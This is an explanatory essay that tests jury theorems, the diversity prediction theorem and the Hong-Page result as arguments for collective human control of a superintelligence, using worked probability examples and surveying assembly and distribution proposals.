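# Jury theorems and the wisdom of crowds as arguments for collective control of superintelligence

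## What is the argument for collective control of superintelligence?

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how the chance of a correct group decision depends on the number of voters. The best known is by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher. *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (Siscoe, 2022) explains that some philosophers have used it to argue for democracy. The "wisdom of crowds" is a looser term for the similar idea that many people together judge better than most of them would alone. Both ideas bear on who should decide what a superintelligence does, if someone builds one. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every mental task.

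The controller of a superintelligence is whoever decides its instructions. The controller could be one person, such as a dictator or the head of a company, or a small group, such as a board or a cabinet. It could also be a state, or an electorate that votes on the instructions. These categories overlap in practice, since one person may run a state. Control is collective when a large number of people decide together.

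The argument for collective control assumes that a superintelligence will obey. Whether anyone can build one that does is a separate, unsettled problem. If it does obey, the remaining worry is the people giving the orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes such cases in its survey of catastrophic risks, but cautions that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

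### The argument in premises

Few people have written out the full crowd-wisdom argument for collective control of superintelligence. The version below is partly reconstructed from claims that different writers make separately.

1. Some decisions about what a superintelligence should do have a correct answer, or at least a clearly better one.
2. On such decisions an ordinary person is more likely to be right than wrong.
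3. People's mistakes are separate enough to cancel when many people vote.
4. So a large group is more likely than one person or a small group to choose the correct option. This is the *accuracy claim*.
5. People with vast power would want very different things, and some would want things that most others consider catastrophic.
6. When many people decide together, unusual wishes offset one another or lose the vote.
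7. So a large group is less likely to produce an extreme outcome, whatever its average accuracy. This is the *moderation claim*.
8. A superintelligence carries out decisions on a huge scale and perhaps irreversibly, so errors and extremes cost far more than in ordinary politics.
9. So if humans are to direct a superintelligence, many of them should direct it together.

The argument above requires only that groups become more reliable as they grow, which is the reading of crowd wisdom preferred in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Some jury theorems imply that a large enough electorate is almost infallible, a conclusion the entry calls untenable.

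Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, come close to this half of the argument. They ask whether the affected public or experts in ethics should settle the norms that an AI follows, and they sketch how a defender of the public might appeal to Condorcet. They are not persuaded that the appeal succeeds as it stands. Real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, and a defender who relies on weaker conditions still has to show that those hold for decisions about AI. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, but many people favour a democratic decision because they doubt that anyone can establish correct answers about values. Experts can also use the theorem by voting among themselves. This last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because a result about the number of voters gives no reason to prefer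 a million members of the public to a thousand people who each judge better.

The moderation claim has a different source. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out its central premise in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024; "x-risk" means existential risk). They argue that people who agree about what is good today may want futures that appal one another once they have far more power. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty now. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would regard the other's future as a radical loss. The page lists one counterargument, that people might substantially agree after long enough reflection.

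The page concludes that empowering particular humans is dangerous. An argument from this to shared control also requires the premise that group decisions moderate unusual wishes. Whether they do depends partly on whether the wishes can be combined. The page quotes an example Grace gives elsewhere, in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, until the two projects compete for the same energy.

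### What the two claims require

The accuracy claim is about the probability of a right answer, while the moderation claim is about how widely outcomes vary and makes sense even where no answer is right.

Suppose a family's suitcase weighs 25 kilograms, and the family wants to know whether it exceeds an airline's limit of 23. Five people lift it and guess 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 kilograms. Three guesses are over the limit, so a majority vote gives the correct answer. The average guess is 24, which is off by one kilogram, while the individual guesses are off by an average of 2.6 kilograms.

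If the family flies often and one member correctly calls "over" or "under" on six suitcases in ten, that member's *probability* of being right, or competence, is 0.6. *Variance* measures how spread out the guesses are. It is the average of the squared distances between each guess and the average guess. Here the distances are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the variance is 8.

Two people's errors are *independent* if one person's guessing too high says nothing about whether the other does. They are *correlated* if the errors tend to occur together, as they will if everyone glances at the same faulty luggage scale before guessing. Split each person's error into a personal part with variance *v* and a shared part with variance *s*, and the error in the average of *n* guesses has variance

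*s* + *v*/*n*.

With *v* = 8 and *s* = 4, one person's error has a variance of 12, five people's average has 5.6, and a thousand people's average has 4.008. Adding relatives shrinks the personal part of the variance but not the part that comes from the scale. Voters don't have to be completely independent, though. Pivato (2017) proved in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule still converges on the correct answer in very large populations if the average covariance between voters (roughly, how much they vary together) becomes small as the population grows.

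Suppose the scale always reads three kilograms light and the family always trusts it. Their answers will be steady and moderate, but the family will pay the excess charge on every bag that weighs between 23 and 26 kilograms. So a group can be moderate without being accurate. A group that is nearly always accurate can also, on rare occasions, do something terrible, which matters a lot if one decision can be irreversible.

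### Three arrangements that people call democratic

"Democratic AI" can mean that a majority directs one system, that a randomly selected assembly directs it, or that each person has their own AI. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Dickens (2026) complains that the word has too many meanings, and distinguishes wide access to AI from a single system that people steer by voting and from a single system under a democratic government. Under a democratic government, voters choose the leaders who give the orders, so a jury theorem would apply at most to that choice.

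Jury theorems apply most directly when a majority votes on the instructions themselves and the question has a correct answer. Many questions do not seem to have one. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where everyone votes on whether the Muslims can buy land for a mosque. The mosque probably does not get built. Masley calls this homogenizing democracy, in which a majority imposes its values on everyone, and contrasts it with pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs some control and some vetoes without letting any of them dominate the rest. More voters would make the mosque's defeat more certain but no fairer. The example is also a problem for the moderation claim, because a result near the middle of the town's opinion may be extreme for the Muslims.

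A citizens' assembly replaces the whole electorate with a sample. Organisers choose members by lottery, so that everyone has a roughly equal chance of a seat, and give them time and information to deliberate. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes assemblies with as few as forty members. In a simple random sample of 200 people, the share holding a given view will usually fall within about seven percentage points of its share in the population, so the assembly starts near the middle of public opinion. During deliberation, members hear the same experts and one another, which makes it harder to assume, as the classic jury theorem does, that their judgments are independent. The diversity theorems, about groups whose members approach a problem in different ways, seem to fit better, and DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, appeals to the "wide diversity of everyday people".

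The jury theorems do not apply if each person has their own AI, because no votes are combined. Dickens sketches a way to reach this arrangement. Everyone gets an assistant short of superintelligence, the technology improves by a step too small for the new version to defeat all the old ones combined, everyone gets the new version, and the process repeats. A developer who kept the new version back would then face a conflict it could not win. Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of avoiding the problem of a developer who refuses to share, and would much rather pause AI development.

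Having more owners can make this arrangement less safe. Suppose that each of 1,000 owners independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ordering a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The outcome then depends on whether the other systems can stop the attack, and Dickens doubts that gradual distribution helps if attacking is easier than defending.

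### Who argues for broad control, and on what grounds

A prominent current proposal concerns the pace of AI development rather than control of a finished superintelligence. In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They compare the race between AI companies, and between Washington and Beijing, to a stag hunt, in which hunters will catch a stag if they all hold their positions, but each may run after a hare for fear that the others are about to. They argue that every competitor would do better in a shared slowdown and breaks away only after losing faith in the rest. The competitors therefore need assurance about one another, which requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators hired by the companies cannot reassure a rival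 government, so Landemore and Tang look to a body independent of both companies and states. To provide this assurance, the assembly needs the rivals' trust; it does not need to be right more often than a committee of experts, though that would be welcome.

Landemore's other writing draws more visibly on crowd wisdom. Landemore has defended democracy with the Hong-Page theorem, a result on diverse problem-solvers, and an assembly proposal in Fortune (2023) included crowdsourcing to draw on the population's "collective intelligence". *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposed three stages of worldwide consultation: a survey conducted and summarised by AI models, live online deliberation, and local and national assemblies leading to a global one. Landemore's case is mostly about who deserves a say, but it adds that a wider range of people will notice things a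 narrower one misses. The evidence is a 2023 project in which Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its outputs were less biased than those of the standard model. That is a benefit of public input, but it falls far short of showing that a majority would find the right answer to a question nobody has faced before.

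Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeals to crowds more directly. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated, and that harnessing "the collective will and wisdom of people" would let society learn from its mistakes. The essay combines two of the arrangements, since users would have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society decides on. It does not explain how society would decide on those bounds.

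Other advocates rely on different grounds. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected the executives making the choices, and asks for governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use "collective control" to mean public input at each stage of building an AI, from collecting data to setting its objectives. They start from human autonomy, and their main tool is social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into a compromise. Reasons like these, including fairness and legitimacy, don't depend on whether a larger group judges better, so the theorems neither support nor weaken them.

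The same distinction was central to a dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and that executives at other companies, including Altman, were defending human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to attribute such a position to him. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) describes how Amodei separates letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story. Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he compared the issue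 to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He had earlier said that there would be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

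## What does Condorcet's jury theorem prove?

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group choosing between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct whatever the group decides. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, that *p* is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent. It then follows that a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The theorem is usually dated to Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785, but Paroush (1998) points out in *Stay away from fair coins* that the book never states it explicitly. The economist Duncan Black put the statement together in the twentieth century from hypothetical cases that Condorcet discusses.

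The theorem concludes that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and that its reliability approaches certainty in the limit. Either conclusion can hold without the other. When some voters are more reliable than others, the majority's reliability can approach certainty without rising each time voters are added. In later versions that allow for shared evidence, it can keep rising but level off below certainty.

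### The formula and some numbers

Suppose three people each have a competence of 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. For any odd number of voters *n*, the same count gives

*P*(*n*) = Σ [*n*! / (*h*! (*n* − *h*)!)] *p*ʰ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ,

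where the sum runs over every number of correct votes *h* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*. The fraction in square brackets is the number of ways to pick which *h* voters are right.

| Voters | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.51 | *p* = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 73.7% | 26.3% |
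| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The last two columns always add up to 100 per cent, since a voter who is right 49 per cent of the time is wrong 51 per cent of the time. A majority of 10,001 such voters is almost always wrong, and one of them picked at random would be right far more often. If each voter is right exactly half the time, the majority is also right half the time, whatever the size of the group.

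Much therefore depends on whether people's average competence is above or below one half, which the theorem takes as given. A vote count does not settle this either. Goodin observes that if 60 per cent of a large electorate supports a proposition, average competence must be about 0.60 or about 0.40, and somebody still has to decide which.

### Why the theorem holds

To see why reliability grows, add two voters to a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the group had a one-vote majority. If the wrong option led by one, both newcomers must be right to overturn it. If the correct option led by one, both must be wrong. Write *q* for 1 − *p*, *m* for the smallest majority, (*n* + 1)/2, and *C* for the number of ways to choose *m* people from *n*. The net change is

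*P*(*n* + 2) − *P*(*n*) = *C* (*pq*)ᵐ (*p* − *q*),

which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Going from one voter to three at *p* = 0.6 adds 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, and takes 0.6 to 0.648. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give an equivalent formula. Each further pair adds less than the pair before it.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. If someone tosses a coin many times, the share of heads settles near the coin's probability of heads, and in the same way the share of voters who are right settles near *p*. This share has an average of *p* and a variance of *pq*/*n*, which is never more than 1/(4*n*). A wrong majority requires the share to fall short of *p* by at least *d* = *p* − ½. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lands at least *d* away from its average is at most its variance divided by *d*².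 Hence

probability of a wrong majority ≤ 1/(4*nd*²),

and for any fixed *d* above zero the right-hand side shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. The bound is crude. For 10,001 voters at 0.51 it allows an error rate of 25 per cent, when the true rate is 2.3 per cent.

Because *d* is squared, a margin ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many voters. For a 95 per cent chance of a correct majority, a group needs about 65 voters at *p* = 0.6, about 6,800 at 0.51 and about 680,000 at 0.501.

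This limits how much the theorem can add to the case for mass participation. If competence is 0.6, an assembly of 1,001 is practically certain to be right, and opening the vote to millions adds almost nothing. If competence is 0.501, the assembly is right about 52.5 per cent of the time and a million voters about 98 per cent of the time. An electorate therefore has a big advantage over an assembly only when people barely do better than chance, and in that case a tiny overestimate of their competence would reverse the conclusion.

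Steingrüber and Baum object that the theorem applies to experts too. Grofman and colleagues give a formula that can measure the experts' advantage, which they call the Dummkopf-Witkopf theorem. It calculates how large a less competent group must be to match a more competent one. By that formula, 1,000 people with a competence of 0.6 are as reliable as about 10.4 million people with a competence of 0.501.

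These probabilities apply before anyone counts the votes. If the two options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds after the count that the winning option is correct are *p*/*q* raised to the power of its lead in votes. At *p* = 0.6, a lead of three gives odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, whether the count was 3 to 0 or 502 to 499. Large electorates are reliable in this model because they usually produce large leads. A narrow result is weak evidence however many people voted.

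*Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) lists even prior odds among Condorcet's assumptions, which matters when interpreting a result. Suppose there was strong reason to think, before the vote, that a proposed instruction to a superintelligence had only a 1 per cent chance of being the right one. A three-vote lead in its favour would raise that chance to about 3 per cent.

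### When some voters are better than others

No real electorate has equally competent voters, but the majority's reliability can still tend to 1 as the group grows. Owen and colleagues proved that it does if average competence stays above one half by a fixed amount, however unevenly competence is spread. Paroush reached the same limit by requiring every voter to exceed one half by some fixed margin. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, requires only that average competence settle at a value above one half as the group grows, which allows many voters to be usually wrong. The Chebyshev bound also covers these cases, with the average in place of *p*, because the variance is still at most 1/(4*n*). Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for the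 limit, still assuming independence.

The fixed margin is essential. Paroush constructed a group in which every voter is better than a coin toss but the majority never approaches certainty. In one such group, the voters' competences are 0.7, 0.6, 0.555, 0.528, 0.514 and so on, falling towards one half so quickly that all the later voters together carry no more information than the first. A majority vote of the whole group is never more reliable than the first voter, at 0.7, even with a million members. In other groups of this kind, the majority's reliability falls to one half.

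In a small committee, an average competence above one half does not guarantee that the majority will be right more often than not. Owen and colleagues give the example of three members with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28, which average 0.52. The first member is always right, so the majority is wrong only when both of the others are wrong, which happens with probability 0.72² ≈ 0.518. The majority is therefore right only 48 per cent of the time.

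Growing reliability is much more fragile than the limit. Let an expert with a competence of 0.9 take on two colleagues with a competence of 0.6, and let the three vote. They are right if the expert is right and at least one colleague agrees, or if the expert is wrong and both colleagues are right:

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792.

An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time forms a committee with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time. Adding two more such colleagues lowers the figure slightly, to 78.6 per cent. Accuracy then rises as the group grows, but it passes 90 per cent only when the group has more than thirty members. A committee designer who knew only that accuracy approaches certainty in very large groups would not expect so many smaller committees to do worse than the expert alone.

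There is a simple test for whether two newcomers help. Suppose the existing members all have competence *p* and both newcomers have competence *r*. Since newcomers matter only when the group has a one-vote majority, the earlier argument about pairs shows that they improve the group exactly when

*r*/(1 − *r*) > √(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The competence newcomers need doesn't depend on the size of the existing group. If existing members have a competence of 0.6, newcomers need just over 0.55. If they join a lone expert with a competence of 0.9, they need more than 0.75. Newcomers can therefore make a group more accurate even if they are less competent than every existing member, but being slightly better than chance is often not enough.

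Giving the stronger members more weight would be better. When errors are independent and the options start out equally likely, the most reliable rule weights each vote by the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right. Grofman and colleagues describe a committee of five with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two best members alone is right 90 per cent of the time, while a simple majority of the five is right about 88 per cent of the time. Under the best weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. The group is then right about 93 per cent of the time.

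Small changes in competence can greatly change how much each member's vote should count. In a group with competences of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the best rule is to follow the third member alone. If the first member's competence rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

Using such weights requires knowing who is competent. One of the thirteen theorems shows how to estimate competence without an answer key, from how often each person agrees with the majority. This method works only if the majority is usually right and people have already answered many comparable questions. Most decisions about superintelligence will lack such a record. Whoever assigned the weights would also have a great deal of power.

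The philosopher David Estlund uses this difficulty to defend broad voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. His argument is mainly about what people owe one another. Choosing members by lottery, which suits a citizens' assembly, addresses the theorem's problem more directly. If organisers draw each group at random from the whole population, a larger group is no longer a smaller one with weaker members added, and reliability again grows with size.

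### More than two options

Few large decisions have only two options. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) extends the theorem to plurality voting, in which each person votes for one of several options and the one with the most votes wins. It still assumes that votes are independent and that, for any given option, every voter has the same probability of choosing it. The only competence it requires is that a voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. The proof again uses the law of large numbers. Each option's share of the vote approaches the probability that a voter chooses it, which is highest for the correct option.

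A voter's competence can therefore be well below one half. Suppose each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. List and Goodin calculate that the correct option wins outright 41 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 60.5 per cent with 51 and 96.5 per cent with 1,001. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct option wins only 48.9 per cent of the time, even with 1,001 voters. The important figure is the gap between the correct option's probability and that of its closest rival. If a wrong option has the probability of 0.40 and the correct one has 0.35, the wrong option wins 96.5 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters.

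The condition also depends on how the ballot divides the options. Suppose 60 per cent of voters correctly want to switch off a system and 40 per cent want to keep it running. If the ballot lists "switch off today" and "switch off next month" as separate options, and the 60 per cent split evenly between them, the system stays on with 40 per cent of the vote, even though no voter has become less competent.

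Ranked ballots can reduce this problem. List and Goodin compared plurality voting with four rules that use rankings, which they derived from the same probabilities using a simple assumption of their own. With 51 voters and probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, plurality voting selects the correct option 67 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The Coombs system, which repeatedly eliminates the option ranked last by the most voters, is almost exactly as accurate as the Borda count. List and Goodin conclude that the choice of rule makes little difference to accuracy once the electorate is reasonably large, but for an assembly of about fifty people, a gain of 9 percentage points seems worthwhile.

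Condorcet also discovered that when voters rank three or more options, the majority's preferences can form a *cycle* even though no individual's do. Suppose three voters rank three policies for a superintelligence from best to worst. The first voter ranks them expand its powers, hold them steady, shut it down. The second ranks them hold, shut down, expand, and the third ranks them shut down, expand, hold. Two of the three prefer expanding to holding, two prefer holding to shutting down, and two prefer shutting down to expanding. If the group votes between two policies and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the outcome.

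List and Goodin show that, with three options, the probability of a cycle tends to 0 as the electorate grows if voters lean even slightly towards the correct option. If their leanings instead follow the pattern of the three voters above, the probability tends to 1. List and Goodin think the first case is more realistic, since observers have found few cycles in real politics.

### Votes on linked questions

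People who steer a superintelligence by voting would vote many times, and their answers would have to be consistent with each other. Suppose they agree that it should build a sunshade in space if and only if the shade would cool the Earth enough and would not disrupt the monsoon. They vote on each condition and on whether to build, and their votes divide them into three equal groups.

| | Cools the Earth enough? | Leaves the monsoon intact? | Build it? |
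|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Last third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every voter is consistent, yet two thirds hold that the first condition is met, two thirds hold that the second is met, and two thirds vote against building. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. An AI told to obey all three votes and the rule everyone accepted would have contradictory instructions, so it or someone else would have to choose which majority to follow.

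Condorcet's own assumptions can make the dilemma almost inevitable, even in a large electorate. Suppose the shade would meet both conditions, and each voter judges each condition correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the other. With 1,001 voters, the majority is practically certain to be right about both. But a voter supports building only after judging both correctly, and the probability of that is 0.6² = 0.36. The other 64 per cent vote against, so a majority against building is also practically certain, and adding voters makes the contradiction more certain. To avoid it, voters need to judge each condition correctly with a probability above about 0.71. With ten independent conditions and a probability of 0.6 on each, only 0.6 per cent of voters would support building.

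The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a group can avoid this problem by voting on the conditions and deriving the conclusion from them, or by voting on the conclusion alone. Which works better depends largely on what the voters are good at judging. In the sunshade example, voting on the conditions gives the right answer. Voting on the conclusion alone gives the right answer only when at least one condition fails, so it is biased towards not building. That bias could be welcome if building by mistake would be irreversible. If voters knew little about cooling or monsoons but could judge well whether such projects succeed, voting on the conclusion would work better.

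Neither method is neutral, and anyone able to choose between them after seeing the votes could choose the result. No general rule removes the problem. In 2002 Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can simultaneously treat all voters alike, treat all propositions alike, accept any consistent set of individual opinions, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective opinions.

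Even when votes have no logical connection, the chance of at least one wrong decision grows with the number of votes. If each of a hundred independent decisions has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all hundred are right is about 13 per cent.

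## What do the diversity theorems add?

Condorcet's theorem deals with votes that are either right or wrong. Many decisions require choosing a number, such as how much of a country's electricity a superintelligence may use, so it matters how far off each person is and in which direction. The best-known data on numerical guesses come from a livestock show in the west of England. Visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787.

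Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, treated the median guess as the voice of the people, because a majority would have rejected any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198 for the ox. The economist Kenneth Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the median was actually 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader raised the matter, was exactly the ox's weight, although about half the competitors missed by 35 pounds or more.

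An exact hit took some luck, because the guesses had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 61.9 pounds. The average of 787 independent guesses with that spread would typically miss by about two pounds, even if the competitors had no shared tendency to guess high or low. Their experience with cattle may explain why they had so little shared tendency. Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most competitors were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and estimated the meat on a living animal as part of their job.

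### The diversity prediction theorem

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, uses a simple identity to explain results like Galton's. A crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, which Page calls their diversity. To derive it, write *s* for one person's guess, *c* for the crowd's average and *t* for the truth. Then

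*s* − *t* = (*s* − *c*) + (*c* − *t*),

and squaring both sides gives

(*s* − *t*)² = (*s* − *c*)² + 2(*s* − *c*)(*c* − *t*) + (*c* − *t*)².

Now average this over everyone in the crowd. The distances *s* − *c* average to zero, because *c* is the average guess, so the middle term disappears. What remains is

(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*s* − *t*)² − average of (*s* − *c*)².

For the family with the suitcase, this is 9 − 8 = 1. For Galton's crowd it is about 3,831 − 3,831 = 0.

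The diversity theorems do not imply that a crowd should be as diverse as possible. The following crowds are all guessing a quantity whose true value is 100.

| Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 120, 150 | 120 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 118, 120, 122 | 120 | 403 | 3 | 400 |
| 118, 120, 152 | 130 | 1,143 | 243 | 900 |
| 118, 120, 62 | 100 | 723 | 723 | 0 |

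Suppose the true value is 100. Guesses of 90, 120 and 150 are far more diverse than guesses of 118, 120 and 122, but both crowds average 120, so both are off by 20. Replacing the 122 with either 152 or 62 makes the second crowd much more diverse, but 152 raises its error to 30 while 62 removes the error. The guess of 62 helps, even though it is further from the truth than 122, because it offsets the other two guesses, which are too high.

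Landemore has written that one more unit of diversity reduces the crowd's error by as much as one more unit of average ability. Romaniega (2023) objects in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that nobody can change one while holding the other fixed, since both depend on the same guesses. Page has sometimes blurred this point too, telling students that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its members think alike. Page is more careful in *The Diversity Bonus*, warning that picking the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

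The identity holds for any numbers, with no assumption about competence or independence, so it guarantees very little. Variance is never negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. The crowd can still do worse than its best member. If the correct answer is 100 and the guesses are 90, 120 and 150, the average is 120, which is further off than the guess of 90. The crowd can even do worse than most of its members. If two people guess 100 and a third guesses 190, the average is 130.

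For the case against a dictator, this means that averaging everyone's guesses is at least as good, on average, as letting one randomly chosen person decide. Averaging may still do worse than a person chosen for being good at the task. The identity also doesn't favour large groups, since it holds equally for three people and three million. Showing that the error shrinks as a group grows requires an assumption about how people's errors are related.

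It also applies only to averages of quantities, and only where squared error is a sensible measure of harm. Suppose 100 milligrams is the highest safe dose of a drug, and three doctors recommend 90, 120 and 150. Following one of them at random gives the patient a one-in-three chance of a safe dose, but the average, 120, is unsafe.

### Diversity trumps ability

Page's better-known result, with the economist Lu Hong, is about people who look for a solution together. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) concludes that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of intelligent problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individual performers. Page explained in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) that the best performers may think about a problem in similar ways, which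 makes them less effective as a group.

In the theorem, a problem is a finite list of options, each with a value. A solver starts at one option and stops at the same option or another. Members of a group take turns: when one is stuck, another tries to improve on the option they have reached, and the group stops when nobody can. With the corrections that later critics made, the theorem needs these conditions:

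1. All solvers value the options in the same way, one option is the best, and no two are equally good.
2. No solver ever moves to a worse option, and a solver who repeats a search gets no further.
3. Each solver, working alone, fails to reach the best option from at least one starting point.
4. At every option except the best, at least one solver can find a better one.
5. One solver performs better on average than any other.
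6. There are unlimited identical copies of each solver, and the two groups come from separate draws.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best performers.

A simplified version of an example from Romaniega shows why. Ada and Ben look for the best of four options.

| Starting option | Value | Ada stops at | Ben stops at |
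|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A |
| B | 0.50 | B | C |
| C | 0.75 | D | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D |

Averaged over the four starting points, Ada reaches a value of 0.75 and Ben 0.69, so Ada is the better solver. But if she starts at A, she gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of her. If she and Ben take turns from A, Ada moves to B, Ben to C and Ada to D. Together they find the best option from any starting point.

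The random draws produce these two groups. Abigail Thompson illustrates this step with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Each face stands for one of six solvers, with the best solver on face one. Fifty throws have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of including every face, so a random group of fifty almost certainly contains all six solvers. The best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the solver on face one.

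Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 20, used in a fixed order, which gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 12 checks the point three places ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then checks seven places ahead of its current position, then twelve, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a better point. Hong and Page ranked the solvers by the average value they reached from all 2,000 starting points. A group of ten solvers picked at random did better than a group of the ten best. The University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* reports the same pattern for groups of 10, 20 and 40.

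Thompson reproduced this result and published the members of two groups. The ten best solvers had ten different step lengths between them, while the ten random solvers had 19 of the possible 20. That difference is enough to explain the random group's advantage. A group gets stuck only at a point that none of its steps can improve on. If the points have random values, a group with *k* different step lengths gets stuck at about one point in every *k* + 1. A group with ten step lengths therefore gets stuck at roughly 180 points on the circle, and a group with 19 at about 100.

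### Landemore's case for democracy

Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2012) used the theorem to defend democracy. It argues, as quoted in *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017), that a democratic procedure is likely to be better than any undemocratic one, including a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. If that is right, it applies directly to a superintelligence whose controller means well.

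Landemore models democracy as open deliberation followed by a majority vote. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face in the coming decades, so nobody knows whose way of thinking it will need. Cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people understand the world and make predictions, is supposed to matter more for solving those problems than individual competence. The easiest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone or, where that is impractical, a random sample. Landemore calls this step "Numbers Trump Ability". A government of experts might do better for a time, but would eventually need someone it had excluded.

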